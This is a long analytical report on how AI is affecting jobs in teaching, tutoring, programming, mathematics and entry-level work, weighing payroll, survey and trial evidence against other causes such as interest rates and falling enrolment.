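Saving time on preparation does not automatically reduce the number of teaching jobs. Suppose a teacher works 48 hours a week, with 24 in class, 16 on preparation and marking, and eight on meetings and parents. A model that halves the preparation and marking saves eight hours, a sixth of the working week. But the school still needs an adult in the room for every lesson, so it can employ fewer teachers only if it gives each of them more lessons or puts more pupils in each class.

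If the school required every teacher to work the full 48 hours, each could teach 30 hours of lessons, and the school would need 20% fewer teachers. The teachers would also be more tired, since an hour of teaching is harder work than an hour of marking. The school could instead ask teachers to spend the time on individual pupils, or let them go home earlier.

Teachers may not use the time AI saves them to improve their lessons. *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price* (Barshay, 2026) describes a ten-week trial with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 pupils at a chain of private schools in Turkey. Randomly chosen teachers got an assistant based on ChatGPT, which they used mainly to write lecture notes, assignments and exams. Their pupils found lessons less enjoyable, less interesting and less important than other pupils did.

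Exam results did not change overall, but they fell among pupils whose teachers had weaker results before the trial. Alp Sungu, who led the study, suspects that good teachers revise what the model writes while weaker ones use it unchanged, but the researchers did not watch any lessons. Teachers in the comparison group could also use other AI tools, so the trial tested this particular assistant, not AI in general.

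If Sungu is right, a school that cuts preparation time may get worse teaching, especially from the teachers it hoped to help. A head teacher who sees only that teachers finish worksheets faster might not notice the decline until students take their exams.

### Fewer children and smaller budgets

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) attributes weak projected job growth in education largely to a declining child population rather than to AI. Tutors are the exception, because the agency expects digital tutors to slow growth in their jobs.

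| Occupation | Jobs in 2024 | Projected jobs in 2034 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All occupations | 170.0 million | 175.2 million | +3.1% |
| All education and library occupations | 9,813,200 | 9,875,400 | +0.6% |
| High school teachers | 1,094,500 | 1,076,700 | −1.6% |
| Tutors | 215,500 | 216,800 | +0.6% |

The figures for high school teachers come from O*NET OnLine's *Arizona Employment Trends*, which also lists the national projections. The other figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

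The projected fall in high school teachers is small compared with the expected fall in students. According to Stacker's *Fastest-growing jobs in education*, the number of Americans finishing high school peaked at 3.86 million in 2025 and will drop to 3.37 million by 2041. If the decline is steady, the number will fall by about 7% by 2034. The comparison is rough because graduates are only one year group, but it suggests that there will be more teachers per student under the projections, the opposite of what would happen if AI were replacing teachers.

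An interviewee in EdSurge (2026) described a second year of falling enrolment, which meant less funding and less need for teachers. The same person expected more demand for speech therapists, social workers and occupational therapists, so schools may be hiring more people for jobs other than teaching.

The number of pupils per teacher is therefore a better sign of AI's effects than the number of teachers. If a district loses 5% of its pupils and 5% of its teachers, the fall in pupils is enough to explain the lost jobs. If it loses 5% of its pupils and 10% of its teachers, each remaining teacher has about 6% more pupils. AI might have made that possible, but a budget cut alone could have the same result.

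New teachers can still find work in a shrinking occupation because others retire or leave. The projections include about 66,200 openings a year for high school teachers, roughly 6% of that workforce.

The job outlook for university teachers depends on the subject. O*NET OnLine's *Browse by Industry* shows faster-than-average projected growth from 2025 to 2035 for business teachers, but slower-than-average growth for art, drama and music teachers. Language models can explain accounting at least as easily as they can teach acting, so exposure to them does not seem to explain the difference. Universities will also have fewer school leavers to recruit.

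### Tutors, homework help and course writers

OpenAI puts tutors among the occupations that could grow with AI, because lower prices would bring in more customers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects AI to limit the number of tutors. Both could be right about demand if families buy much more tutoring once it is cheap but get most of it from software.

Pay data will not soon show whether language models have reduced tutors' earnings. The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts tutors' median pay at $40,090 in 2024, but its wage figures exclude the self-employed, and therefore many private tutors. Pay also varies widely, from $26,262 at the 10th percentile to $91,951 at the 90th, according to ASU, so an average could hide heavy losses in one part of the market.

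Homework help is probably the easiest service to replace, because many customers want answers more than lessons. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 Chinese secondary school students over 30 months and compared those who started using AI at different times. AI raised homework scores by 18% and cut homework time by 30%, but scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. Students chose when to start, so some of the fall may have other causes.

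Companies that sell homework help, such as Chegg, now compete with chatbots that give the same answers for little or nothing. The fall in exam scores could help human tutors, if parents decide to pay someone to make sure their child does the work. Some university teachers have already changed how they use homework. *What's Old Is New* (2026) describes a probability course in which students still handed in written work, but only their performance in weekly small-group tutorials counted towards the homework part of their grade. If more courses did this, universities might need more people to run tutorials and fewer to mark problem sets.

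Course writers are less protected than tutors. Someone who writes exercises for a language-learning app such as Duolingo produces short texts to a fixed pattern and never meets the learner. Once the app has 500 good exercises for beginners in Spanish, a model can draft an equivalent set in Portuguese, and a fluent speaker can correct it much faster than they could write it. The closest good evidence on employment is the fall in freelance writing and translation jobs after ChatGPT's release, since much of that work was also short and easy to hand over.

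People who design training for employers may do better. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 10.8% more training and development specialists by 2034, partly because companies will need them to teach employees to use AI. Their job involves finding out what a company's staff cannot do, which is harder to hand to a model than writing Spanish exercises.

### Which teaching jobs belong on the list

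People who listed teaching as a threatened job were mostly wrong about schoolteachers. A model can do much of the work around a lesson, but the number of teachers depends mainly on how many classes need an adult. University teachers' jobs are less secure, because their students need less supervision and a university can more easily put a lecture online. Even so, the trials give no reason to think that a university could get the same results without an instructor.

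Large language models threaten course writers most, although the evidence for this is indirect. They also threaten tutors who prepare motivated adults for standardized tests. A tutor who sits with a bored 12-year-old and makes sure the work gets done is much safer, at least until children start asking software for help without being told to.

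## What has happened to programmers and mathematicians

The number of Americans who write code for a living is still growing, but only about a fifth as fast as it did before ChatGPT. Official figures are much less informative about mathematicians, because the occupation is tiny and most people who use mathematics at work have other job titles.

### How many coders there would have been

In *AI and Coder Employment*, Crane and Soto (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Board, estimated how many more coding jobs the United States would have if growth had not slowed after ChatGPT. O*NET rates the importance of computer programming in most occupations on a scale from 1 to 5, and they counted as coders everyone in occupations that scored above 2.76. Computer programmers scored 4.75, but the group also includes network administrators, web developers and physicists. The cut-off narrowly excludes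 managers of computer departments, who scored 2.75. The group makes up 3.7% of American workers, or about 5.7 million people.

O*NET has no programming score for software developers, and its list of their tasks barely mentions coding, so a prediction based on that list came to only 2.28. That score would have excluded the largest coding occupation. Crane and Soto set it to 4 instead, because many developers had described their duties in a 2018 census survey with phrases like "write code".

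They then tracked the group in the government's monthly household survey. Before November 2022, coder employment grew by about 4.9% a year, and since then it has grown by about 1%.

Some of that slowdown might have nothing to do with coding. Interest rates rose in 2022, and people spent less online after the pandemic, so software companies had reasons to stop hiring anyone. To allow for this, Crane and Soto calculated how coder employment would have changed if coders had simply followed the industries they work in:

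z = Σ sᵢ × gᵢ

where sᵢ is the share of coders who work in industry i, and gᵢ is the growth in that industry's employment, leaving out the coders themselves. Suppose 60% of coders work for software contractors, whose other staff grows by 5%, and 40% work for banks, whose other staff shrinks by 1%. Coder employment should then grow by 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 1 = 2.6%. If it grows by only 1%, something held back coders in particular.

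After this correction, annual growth in coder employment was still about 3.2 percentage points lower than before ChatGPT. The estimate is 3.0 points excluding the pandemic months and 4.4 excluding 2022 and 2023. Growth that is 3 points lower each year for three years amounts to roughly 500,000 fewer coding jobs. Crane and Soto do not conclude that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs from the economy, because many of the affected workers would have found work in other occupations, including some that now involve more coding.

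The method was also tried on older cases, including bank tellers. Cash machines took over much of the tellers' work, yet the number of tellers stayed roughly flat from about 1980. The method shows that the number would have grown sharply if tellers had kept their share of bank jobs. Coders may be in a similar position, with their share of jobs in their industries shrinking while their total number stays steady.

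The timing is less convincing. The gap between actual and expected employment widened mainly from the middle of 2024, which makes sense if companies took a while to trust the tools. But a statistical test for sudden changes dates the break to June 2022, five months before ChatGPT. Crane and Soto suspect that the test could not separate the effects of the end of the pandemic from those of the chatbot's arrival.

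The effect of a tax change that came into force in 2022 could also be mistaken for that of AI. Companies could no longer deduct research costs all at once, and these costs usually include developers' salaries, so coders became more expensive relative to other staff. However, the slowdown also appears in industries with few coders, where the tax change probably mattered less. The choice of occupations affects the estimates more. When Crane and Soto made the group about 25% larger or smaller, nearly all stayed negative, but about half were no longer statistically significant.

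The correction for industries could be wrong in either direction. In industries where coders make up more than a tenth of the staff, growth in coder employment slowed by 6.2 points, of which the correction accounts for about 2.7. But payroll data in the same paper show that total employment in these industries went from growing about 4% a year to shrinking 1%. Those totals include the coders, so the comparison is rough, but the household survey may have missed part of the slump. If so, the 3-point estimate is too high.

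It could also be too low, because the correction treats every industry's decline as unrelated to AI. About a third of coders work in computer systems design, an industry that includes many software contractors. If clients now use a model to build small programs themselves, the contractors lose business and cut all kinds of staff. The correction would then attribute the lost coding jobs to the industry's decline, even though AI caused both.

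Even if AI did slow hiring, it may not have made coders more productive yet. A company that expects to need fewer coders in two years might stop hiring now to avoid layoffs later.

### Programmers and developers

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts programmers separately from software developers. According to its *Computer Programmers*, programmers turn developers' designs into instructions that a computer can follow, and test and repair the result. Developers design the software and usually write some of it too.

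There were about 1.72 million software developers in 2025, according to WageDex's *Software Developer Job Outlook*. Programmers held 121,200 jobs in 2024. In each of its last three sets of projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected one occupation to grow and the other to shrink.

| Period | Software developers | Computer programmers | All occupations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023–33 | +17.9% | −9.6% | +4.0% |
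| 2024–34 | +15.8% | −6% | +3.1% |
| 2025–35 | +10.2% | −7.3% | +3.5% |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives two reasons for the decline in programming jobs. It expects companies to automate repetitive programming, using AI among other tools, and developers to take over some of the harder programming. It projects 5,500 openings a year for programmers in 2024–34, all of them to replace people who leave the occupation.

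The outlook for developers has also worsened. The agency cut their projected growth by more than a third in one year. Its older figures imply about 1.96 million developers in 2034, while its new projection is 1.89 million in 2035. That is still 174,700 more than in 2025, and the projected growth rate is nearly three times the average for all occupations.

Job titles don't separate designing software from writing code to someone else's specification very well, which limits how far these projections support the view that design is safer. Many of the developers in the census survey described their work simply as writing code, and the agency notes that the duties overlap in some businesses. If a company renames its programmers "developers", it moves them from a shrinking occupation to a growing one without changing what they do.

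Renaming cannot explain the slowdown that Crane and Soto found, because their group contains both occupations. Their results also changed little when they left out developers, so the slowdown extends to other people who code.

### Job openings and hires

Openings for software developers on the job site Indeed fell by more than half over 2022 and 2023 and have partly recovered. Indeed Hiring Lab, the site's research department, reports that they rose by almost 15% between late February 2025 and June 2026, while total openings fell by 7%. Developer openings were still 27.5% below their February 2020 level.

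The researchers measured the recovery from the launch of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but the size of the recovery depends on the starting date. In FRED's *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*, where February 2020 is 100, the index was 66 on February 7, 2025, and rose about 10% from that day to June 2026. With either starting date, the recovery happened while coding agents were spreading, which does not fit the prediction that they would immediately end demand for developers.

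Senior roles made up 71% of the increase between May 2025 and May 2026, so the recovery helped beginners much less.

More recent data suggest that demand has stopped growing, at least at technology companies. Rachitsky (2026), in *State of the tech job market*, used data from TrueUp, which tracks openings at more than 9,000 such companies worldwide. Engineering openings grew by 29% in 2024 and 15% in 2025, but by only 2.5% in the year to November 2026, and there were fewer in November than in March.

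American companies hired about 113,000 software engineers between May 2025 and April 2026. Hiring has fallen every year since its peak of 239,000 in 2022. Hiring can fall even if the total number of engineers is stable, because engineers who are nervous about the market stay in their jobs and companies have fewer departures to replace.

Since January 2024, openings have risen by 44% while hires have fallen by 17%. Rachitsky concludes that great engineers are getting harder to hire. That may be true, but the openings are worldwide and the hires are only those in the United States, so companies could be recruiting in other countries instead. Some employers also leave advertisements up for months without being in much of a hurry to fill the jobs.

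Indeed's figures cover employers of every kind, which may be why they look better than the hiring figures for 2026. Similarly, coder employment has still grown by about 2% a year since ChatGPT's release in industries with few coders, such as retail or insurance, but has been flat in industries with many.

Product managers, who decide what a product should do, have fared better than engineers. Their openings at technology companies have grown by 56% since the start of 2023, compared with 43% for engineers, and product management is the only one of the five main product jobs whose share of hiring has increased since 2021. If models make code cheap to produce, companies may need more people to decide which software is worth building. Those people do not have to come from engineering, and many product managers do not write code.

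### How much faster developers work with AI

Early trials found that coding assistants helped beginners most. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarises two of them. In one, developers with GitHub Copilot finished a small JavaScript task 55.8% faster than developers without it. In the other, which covered 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, the average gain was 26%. Junior developers accounted for most of it, and senior developers who knew their code well gained little or nothing.

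METR tested experienced developers on their own open-source projects. Each developer listed tasks they meant to do anyway, and a random draw determined which ones they could use AI for. Between February and June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers were working on software they already understood, and reading and correcting a model's suggestions can take more time than the suggestions save.

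A second trial began in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents that can work on a task for a while without help. It covered more than 800 tasks by 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. METR (2026) reports that those ten took 18% less time on tasks with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect.

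METR considers these results unreliable because developers' preference for working with AI affected who joined the trial and which tasks they included. Some refused to join because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI. The drop in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged people from joining. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI.

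One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Suppose the developer has eight tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and two that AI cuts from 20 hours to two. All ten take 80 hours by hand and 44 with AI, a saving of 45%. If the developer keeps the two big tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

Developers often start an agent on one task and work on something else while it runs, which also made it hard for them to report how long the first task took. Some wrote more tests or documentation when they had AI to help, so the finished work could differ with and without AI.

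METR therefore decided to change the design. It is considering shorter and better-paid trials, tasks that the researchers choose, and trials that assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none. The last option would stop people from withholding particular tasks, but it would make enthusiasts even less willing to sign up. METR also plans to rely more on surveys and records of how developers work.

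Those sources give much higher figures. METR (2026) examined the records of seven of its own technical staff in January 2026 and estimated that Claude Code made the tasks they used it for between 1.5 and 13 times faster. METR treats this as a loose upper limit on the staff's gains, because people give an agent the tasks it is good at and also use it for work they would never have bothered to do by hand.

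For the same reason, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about the value of their work as well as its speed. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but if nobody would have spent a week on it, it is probably not worth a week's pay. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, according to *METR’s latest AI survey says developers feel faster, but value is murkier* (2026). Even the lower figures may be too high, since METR had earlier found developers' estimates of their own gains quite unreliable.

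Epoch AI instead studied finished work by 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, now the name of OpenAI's coding agent. It used language models to estimate how long each contribution would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the days on which someone contributed contained work estimated at more than 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI regards its estimates as an upper limit on the time saved. People who build a coding agent are also likely to be unusually good at using one.

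A large gain on some tasks can mean a modest gain overall. If an agent makes half of a developer's work three times faster and doesn't change the rest, the developer can produce 1.5 times as much, and a company would need 50% more software to keep all its developers busy.

Coder employment has not fallen, so if gains of that size were already common, demand for software must have grown enormously. It seems more likely that most companies had gained much less by January 2026, when Crane and Soto's data end. The best agents had existed for only a few months by then, so these employment figures are little help in predicting how companies will respond to those agents.

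### Mathematicians and people who use mathematics

Only 2,220 people in the United States were officially classified as mathematicians in May 2024. Far more people use mathematics in jobs with other names. The website Singulariki republishes government figures alongside the exposure scores that human raters gave in the study by Eloundou and colleagues.

| Occupation | Jobs in May 2024 | Median pay | Projected change, 2024–34 | Exposure (β) |
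| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematicians | 2,220 | $121,680 | −0.7% | 69% |
| Actuaries | 28,340 | $125,770 | +21.8% | 54% |
| Statisticians | 29,800 | $103,300 | +8.5% | 74% |
| Operations research analysts | 107,760 | $91,290 | +21.5% | 63% |
| Data scientists | 233,440 | $112,590 | +33.5% | 58% |

The first row leaves out most people who would call themselves mathematicians, because the statistics count mathematics professors as university teachers. The largest employers of mathematicians and statisticians are the federal government and research companies. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects federal jobs to fall by 3.4% between 2025 and 2035.

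Before language models could do much mathematics, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expected the number of jobs for mathematicians not to grow in the decade to 2031. The occupation is so small that a projected fall of 0.7% is about 16 jobs, which one laboratory could create or eliminate in a year.

Official data cannot yet show whether the proofs of 2026 have affected mathematicians' jobs. The latest pay and employment survey is from May 2025, and the latest projections came out in August 2026, before OpenAI's 722 manuscripts and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

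University posts may change slowly even once the data are up to date. A department that teaches calculus to 2,000 engineering students needs about as many lecturers whether or not a model can prove theorems. Research fellowships are less protected, because universities and funders pay for them mainly to get new results. Many young mathematicians hold these fellowships between a doctorate and a permanent post. If funders bought computing time instead, the number of professors might stay the same for years while it became harder to become one.

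Data scientists combine statistics with programming. They outnumber mathematicians by about a hundred to one, so they are a better test of whether mathematical skill is gaining value. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects their number to grow by 34.6% from 2025 to 2035, ten times as fast as total employment. It expects companies to need them to develop and use AI.

CIO Dive reports that Indeed's postings for data and analytics jobs fell by 13% in the year to October 2025. Laura Ullrich, Indeed's director of economic research, attributed the fall partly to companies having hired too many people after the pandemic. The postings also include jobs for analysts who mostly write database queries and make charts. Models do these tasks well, so the number of analyst jobs could shrink while the number of data scientists grows. One year of decline does not refute a ten-year projection, but it is a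 reason not to count on the projected jobs.

Knowing mathematics does not guarantee good prospects either. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *It adds up* (2026) projects only 1% more economists over the decade to 2034. It projects 4% fewer cost estimators, who work out what a building or product will cost, and 5% fewer people in the group that includes claims adjusters and appraisers. All of these jobs require skill with numbers, but some of these workers apply fairly standard calculations to information a company already has. Actuaries also calculate from standard data, so the type of mathematics alone doesn't explain their much better outlook.

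### Whether technical skills pay more than before

Programmers and mathematicians earn far more than most people, but they already did before ChatGPT. Median pay figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics for 2024 and from WageDex for 2025 show no sign that technical workers' pay has risen faster than everyone else's, as it should have if language models have made technical skill more valuable.

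| Occupation | May 2024 | May 2025 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer programmers | $98,670 | $100,390 | +1.7% |
| Computer systems analysts | $103,790 | $105,850 | +2.0% |
| Computer network architects | $130,390 | $134,050 | +2.8% |
| All occupations | $49,500 | $50,980 | +3.0% |

The table omits software developers because the 2024 figure combines them with software testers, who earn less. Advertised pay for software development jobs rose by 2.1% in the year to December 2025 (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2026). It would probably have risen more if developers had suddenly become much more valuable.

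Programmers do no better over a longer period. MyFuture's *Computer Programmers* gives their median pay in 2023 as $99,700, so it rose by only 0.7% in two years. Technical writers' median pay rose by 13% over the same period. This is the opposite of what we would expect if programmers were gaining while writers lost, though the technical writers' figure is not very reliable.

Crane and Soto also found no visible break in coders' average wages in 2022, but they warn that changes in who has a job could hide one. If companies hire fewer beginners, the remaining coders are older and better paid on average, so average pay should rise even if nobody gets a raise. The lack of a visible rise may therefore mean that pay has slipped a little for coders with the same experience.

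Some technical workers seem to be earning more. Indeed's chief economist, Svenja Gudell, told Fortune (2026) that employers are willing to pay extra for people with AI skills. By April 2026, more than 47% of software development postings mentioned AI. At the end of 2025, nearly 45% of data and analytics postings did, compared with about 15% in marketing and 9% in human resources, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. Employers apparently look for AI skills most often in people who also have technical skills.

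This could be a temporary shortage of people who build AI systems, which would be weak evidence of the value of programming in general. The AI companies themselves employ too few people to matter much. Crane and Soto estimate that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together employ fewer than 15,000 people, many of whom are not coders. Even six times that number would be less than 2% of American coders.

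But many other companies advertise for AI engineers. Jobs with AI in the title made up 37% of the increase in software postings between May 2025 and May 2026. Postings rose by about 14% in the year to April, so they would have risen by roughly 9% without those jobs. Demand for ordinary software work has therefore recovered too, though openings have recovered more than pay.

Programmers also differ from the accounting clerks, who became fewer and better paid. The official projections show fewer programmers too, but programmers' pay has hardly moved, most likely because the harder work is going to developers, as the agency assumes. A programmer who learns to design systems may benefit, but probably by becoming a developer, and judging by the job advertisements, employers mostly want developers who already have experience.

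## Whether exposed occupations are losing jobs, and whether AI is the cause

In a large sample of American payroll records, people in their early twenties hold fewer jobs in the occupations most exposed to AI than they did when OpenAI released ChatGPT, but older workers do not. Economists disagree about how much of the decline AI caused, because interest rates rose and a pandemic hiring boom ended around the same time. None of the main studies compares exposed jobs that depend on words with exposed jobs that depend on numbers.

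### Young workers in payroll records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. The paper was revised in August 2026 with data up to June. Its main sample has between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, all at companies that appear in the records every month from January 2021. The researchers ranked occupations by GPT-4's exposure ratings from the study by Eloundou and colleagues, then divided the occupations into fifths.

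The study found no sign of AI destroying jobs across the economy. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it grew by about 4%.

Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. If each group had started with 100 young workers, the more exposed group would now have 89 and the other 110, a shortfall of 19%. This shortfall is the study's main result, and it was 15% in July 2025. Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment grew by about 10% in the two most exposed fifths.

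Young people's employment in exposed occupations weakened because companies hired fewer of them. Departures also fell, by at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. It therefore became harder for new graduates to get an exposed job, but young people who already had one were no more likely to leave it than before. Base pay changed by similar amounts in more and less exposed occupations, though the records leave out bonuses and shares, which are largest in well-paid exposed jobs.

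### Automation, software developers and codified knowledge

The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues took the shares of automated and augmented use in each occupation from Anthropic's records of Claude conversations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in automated use. Augmented use had no clear association with employment growth in this age group, but was associated with slightly faster growth among workers over 40.

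This pattern is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because higher interest rates would not obviously hurt beginners most in occupations where people use Claude to automate work. But work that someone can hand to Claude in a single request may also be easy to hand to a contractor abroad, so other causes, such as offshoring, could produce a similar pattern.

Employment among software developers shows the same split by age. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the results every month, shows large declines for developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines for the next-youngest groups and growth for the rest. Sivan, who writes a newsletter on AI, says the study's first version showed a 20% fall for the youngest developers between October 2022 and July 2025.

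The overall result does not depend on developers, however. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out every computer occupation, the gap in young workers' employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations narrowed only slightly, from 19.3 to 19.0 percentage points.

They also tested whether AI replaces codified knowledge more easily than tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. They had a language model rate 7,514 job titles from 1 to 10 on how much they rely on each kind of knowledge. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, and older workers' employment grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge.

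The theory makes sense, since a model is trained on the same kind of textbooks a new graduate has studied but lacks the experience a worker gains from ten years of dealing with customers. But the result for young workers was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the share of graduates in each occupation, so it may only show that jobs requiring degrees have become harder to get. The result for older workers still held after this adjustment.

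### What a difference-in-differences estimate assumes

Many studies of AI and employment use a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in an exposed group with the change in a less exposed one. In an invented example, young people hold 1,000 jobs in exposed occupations and 1,000 in other occupations before ChatGPT. Three years later they hold 900 and 1,050. The calculation goes like this:

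1. Employment in the exposed group changed by −100.
2. Employment in the other group changed by +50.
3. The economist assumes that, without AI, the exposed group would also have gained 50 jobs.
4. The estimated effect of AI is −100 − 50 = −150 jobs.

With E for the exposed group, C for the comparison group, and 0 and 1 for before and after, the estimate is

(E₁ − E₀) − (C₁ − C₀)

The third step is the "parallel trends" assumption. Economists can't check it directly, because nobody can observe the exposed occupations in a world without ChatGPT. They can check whether the two groups moved together before ChatGPT's release. If they did, the assumption is more believable, but this does not prove it.

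The subtraction also removes any effect that AI has on both groups. Suppose each group would have grown to 1,100 jobs without AI. AI has left the exposed group with 200 fewer jobs than that and the other group with 50 fewer, perhaps because people who lost office jobs spend less in shops. The true loss is 250 jobs, but the estimate is still 150.

The estimate can also be too high. If neither group would have grown without AI, and the 50 extra jobs in the other group went to people who could not find exposed jobs, then AI eliminated only 100 jobs in the exposed group, and young people as a whole lost 50.

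The two most exposed fifths of occupations provided about 57% of young workers' jobs in November 2022. If those jobs would otherwise have grown by 10%, the 19% shortfall means young people missed out on about 12 jobs for every 100 they held at that time. But their total employment fell by only 2%. The overall loss is smaller than 12 per 100 if some of them instead took less exposed jobs that employers created because applicants were available.

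### How much of the gap other differences explain

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several explanations other than AI, but they do not claim to have measured AI's effect. The table shows how much less young workers' employment grew in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed, at companies with records since 2018. The ranges are calculated from the study's standard errors.

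| What the estimate allows for | Gap in growth, November 2022 to June 2026 | Approximate 95% range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | −18 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of graduates | −9 points | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 points | −19 to +3 |

Allowing for education halves the gap, which economists can interpret in two ways. If the pandemic damaged students' education and made graduates less attractive to employers, the smaller figure is closer to AI's effect. If AI replaces what universities teach, allowing for education removes part of AI's effect. Education is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because young workers also lost jobs in exposed occupations with few graduates.

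The gap is also much larger in the payroll sample than in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13 points in the payroll records and 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero, in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The two sources agree in professional services, information and finance, where the gap was 23 points in one and 21 in the other. They disagree most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young workers' employment growing faster in exposed jobs than in other jobs. A change in how the Census Bureau weights survey responses may explain part of the disagreement.

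Some results also depend on how the researchers prepared the data. About 30% of the sample had no job title, and the researchers filled many of these gaps from the same worker's other records. This raised the estimated fall in the most exposed fifth from 8% to 12%.

Comparisons within the same company were even more sensitive to the data revision. In the study's first version, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 11% after allowing for each company's overall hiring. With the revised data, the same method gives a fall of about 5%, which is not statistically significant, although the estimate for the second most exposed fifth held up.

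### Unemployment and new jobs in a national survey

In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic used the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, to compare unemployment among the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure and the 30% who had none. Unemployment in the exposed group may have risen very slightly relative to the other group since ChatGPT's release, but the change was too small to distinguish from zero.

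The test could detect a relative rise of about one percentage point. Unemployment in the exposed group was around 3%, so the test should detect a recession for office workers that doubled it to 6%. It might miss a rise to 3.7%, even though that would mean almost a quarter more people out of work.

Unemployment among young people in exposed occupations was also flat. But this measure can miss people who have just left university, because they often have no previous occupation for the survey to record and may stop looking for work. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore also measured the share of people aged 22 to 25 who started a new job each month. The rate for unexposed jobs stayed at about 2% a month, while the rate for highly exposed jobs fell by about half a percentage point. Relative to unexposed jobs, the rate for exposed jobs was on average 14% lower after ChatGPT's release than in 2022.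 There was no such fall among older workers.

The 14% figure is only just statistically significant, and people often misreport job changes in surveys. Some of the young people may have stayed in their old jobs or gone back to university. Still, the figure agrees in direction with the payroll study and comes from a survey designed to represent the whole country.

### Exposed jobs got worse before ChatGPT

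The main objection to blaming AI is that exposed occupations' problems began before ChatGPT's release. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, used monthly unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the chance that a worker in each of 22 broad occupational groups was claiming benefits. The chance is usually lower in exposed groups, such as computing, than in less exposed ones, such as construction. The gap began to narrow in early 2022, months before the release, and disappeared in some later quarters.

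Unemployment risk in the most exposed groups levelled off after ChatGPT's release, when AI should have started to raise it. The coding assistant GitHub Copilot became publicly available in June 2022, but it cannot explain an earlier rise that also affected office staff, engineers and lawyers.

These records miss the people the payroll study focuses on most, because a graduate who has never had a job usually cannot claim unemployment insurance. If companies stop hiring beginners but keep their existing staff, claims can stay level while it gets harder to start a career.

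Frank and colleagues also examined the LinkedIn profiles of more than 10 million graduates. The classes of 2021 and 2022 got a smaller share of newly started jobs in highly exposed occupations than earlier classes had at the same stage, and this decline too began before ChatGPT. They also got a smaller share of well-paid jobs in general, which suggests that the whole job market had weakened for graduates.

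The same study used 3 million university syllabuses to estimate how much of each graduate's coursework covered tasks that language models can do. After ChatGPT's release, graduates with more of this coursework found their first jobs slightly sooner than similar graduates with less, and earned slightly more if they entered highly exposed occupations. This suggests that AI had not made those skills worthless.

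The differences are tiny, and the most recent syllabuses date from 2017. Students also choose their courses, so the most employable ones may have chosen differently. Studying exposed skills still seems to have helped graduates compete for exposed jobs, but in the same data, the extra pay that went with a more exposed first job shrank by about 70% after ChatGPT's release.

### Interest rates and the pandemic hiring boom

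Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), two economists at Google, also think the decline began too early for AI to be a plausible cause. In the payroll study, employment of young workers in exposed occupations started falling almost immediately after ChatGPT's release, and few employers could have reorganised their hiring around a chatbot within weeks. Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) reports that the two economists blame the Federal Reserve, which raised interest rates by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023.

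Frank and colleagues also found that unemployment risk in exposed occupations followed interest rates. Once they accounted for this, ChatGPT's release explained almost nothing more. But interest rates and AI use both rose during much of this period, so their effects are hard to tell apart in a statistical model.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, replied that interest rates affect employment overall but do not explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more. Occupations sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low exposure to AI, which is why allowing for interest rates made no difference in the table above. However, the measure of sensitivity comes from data before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may not capture how higher rates affected software companies.

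The end of the pandemic boom explains some of the decline. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed, and it has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the boom, and were roughly complete by November 2022. The other 17 came later, and the gap between the two groups was still widening in 2026, well after interest rates had peaked. Something else must have contributed, though not necessarily AI.

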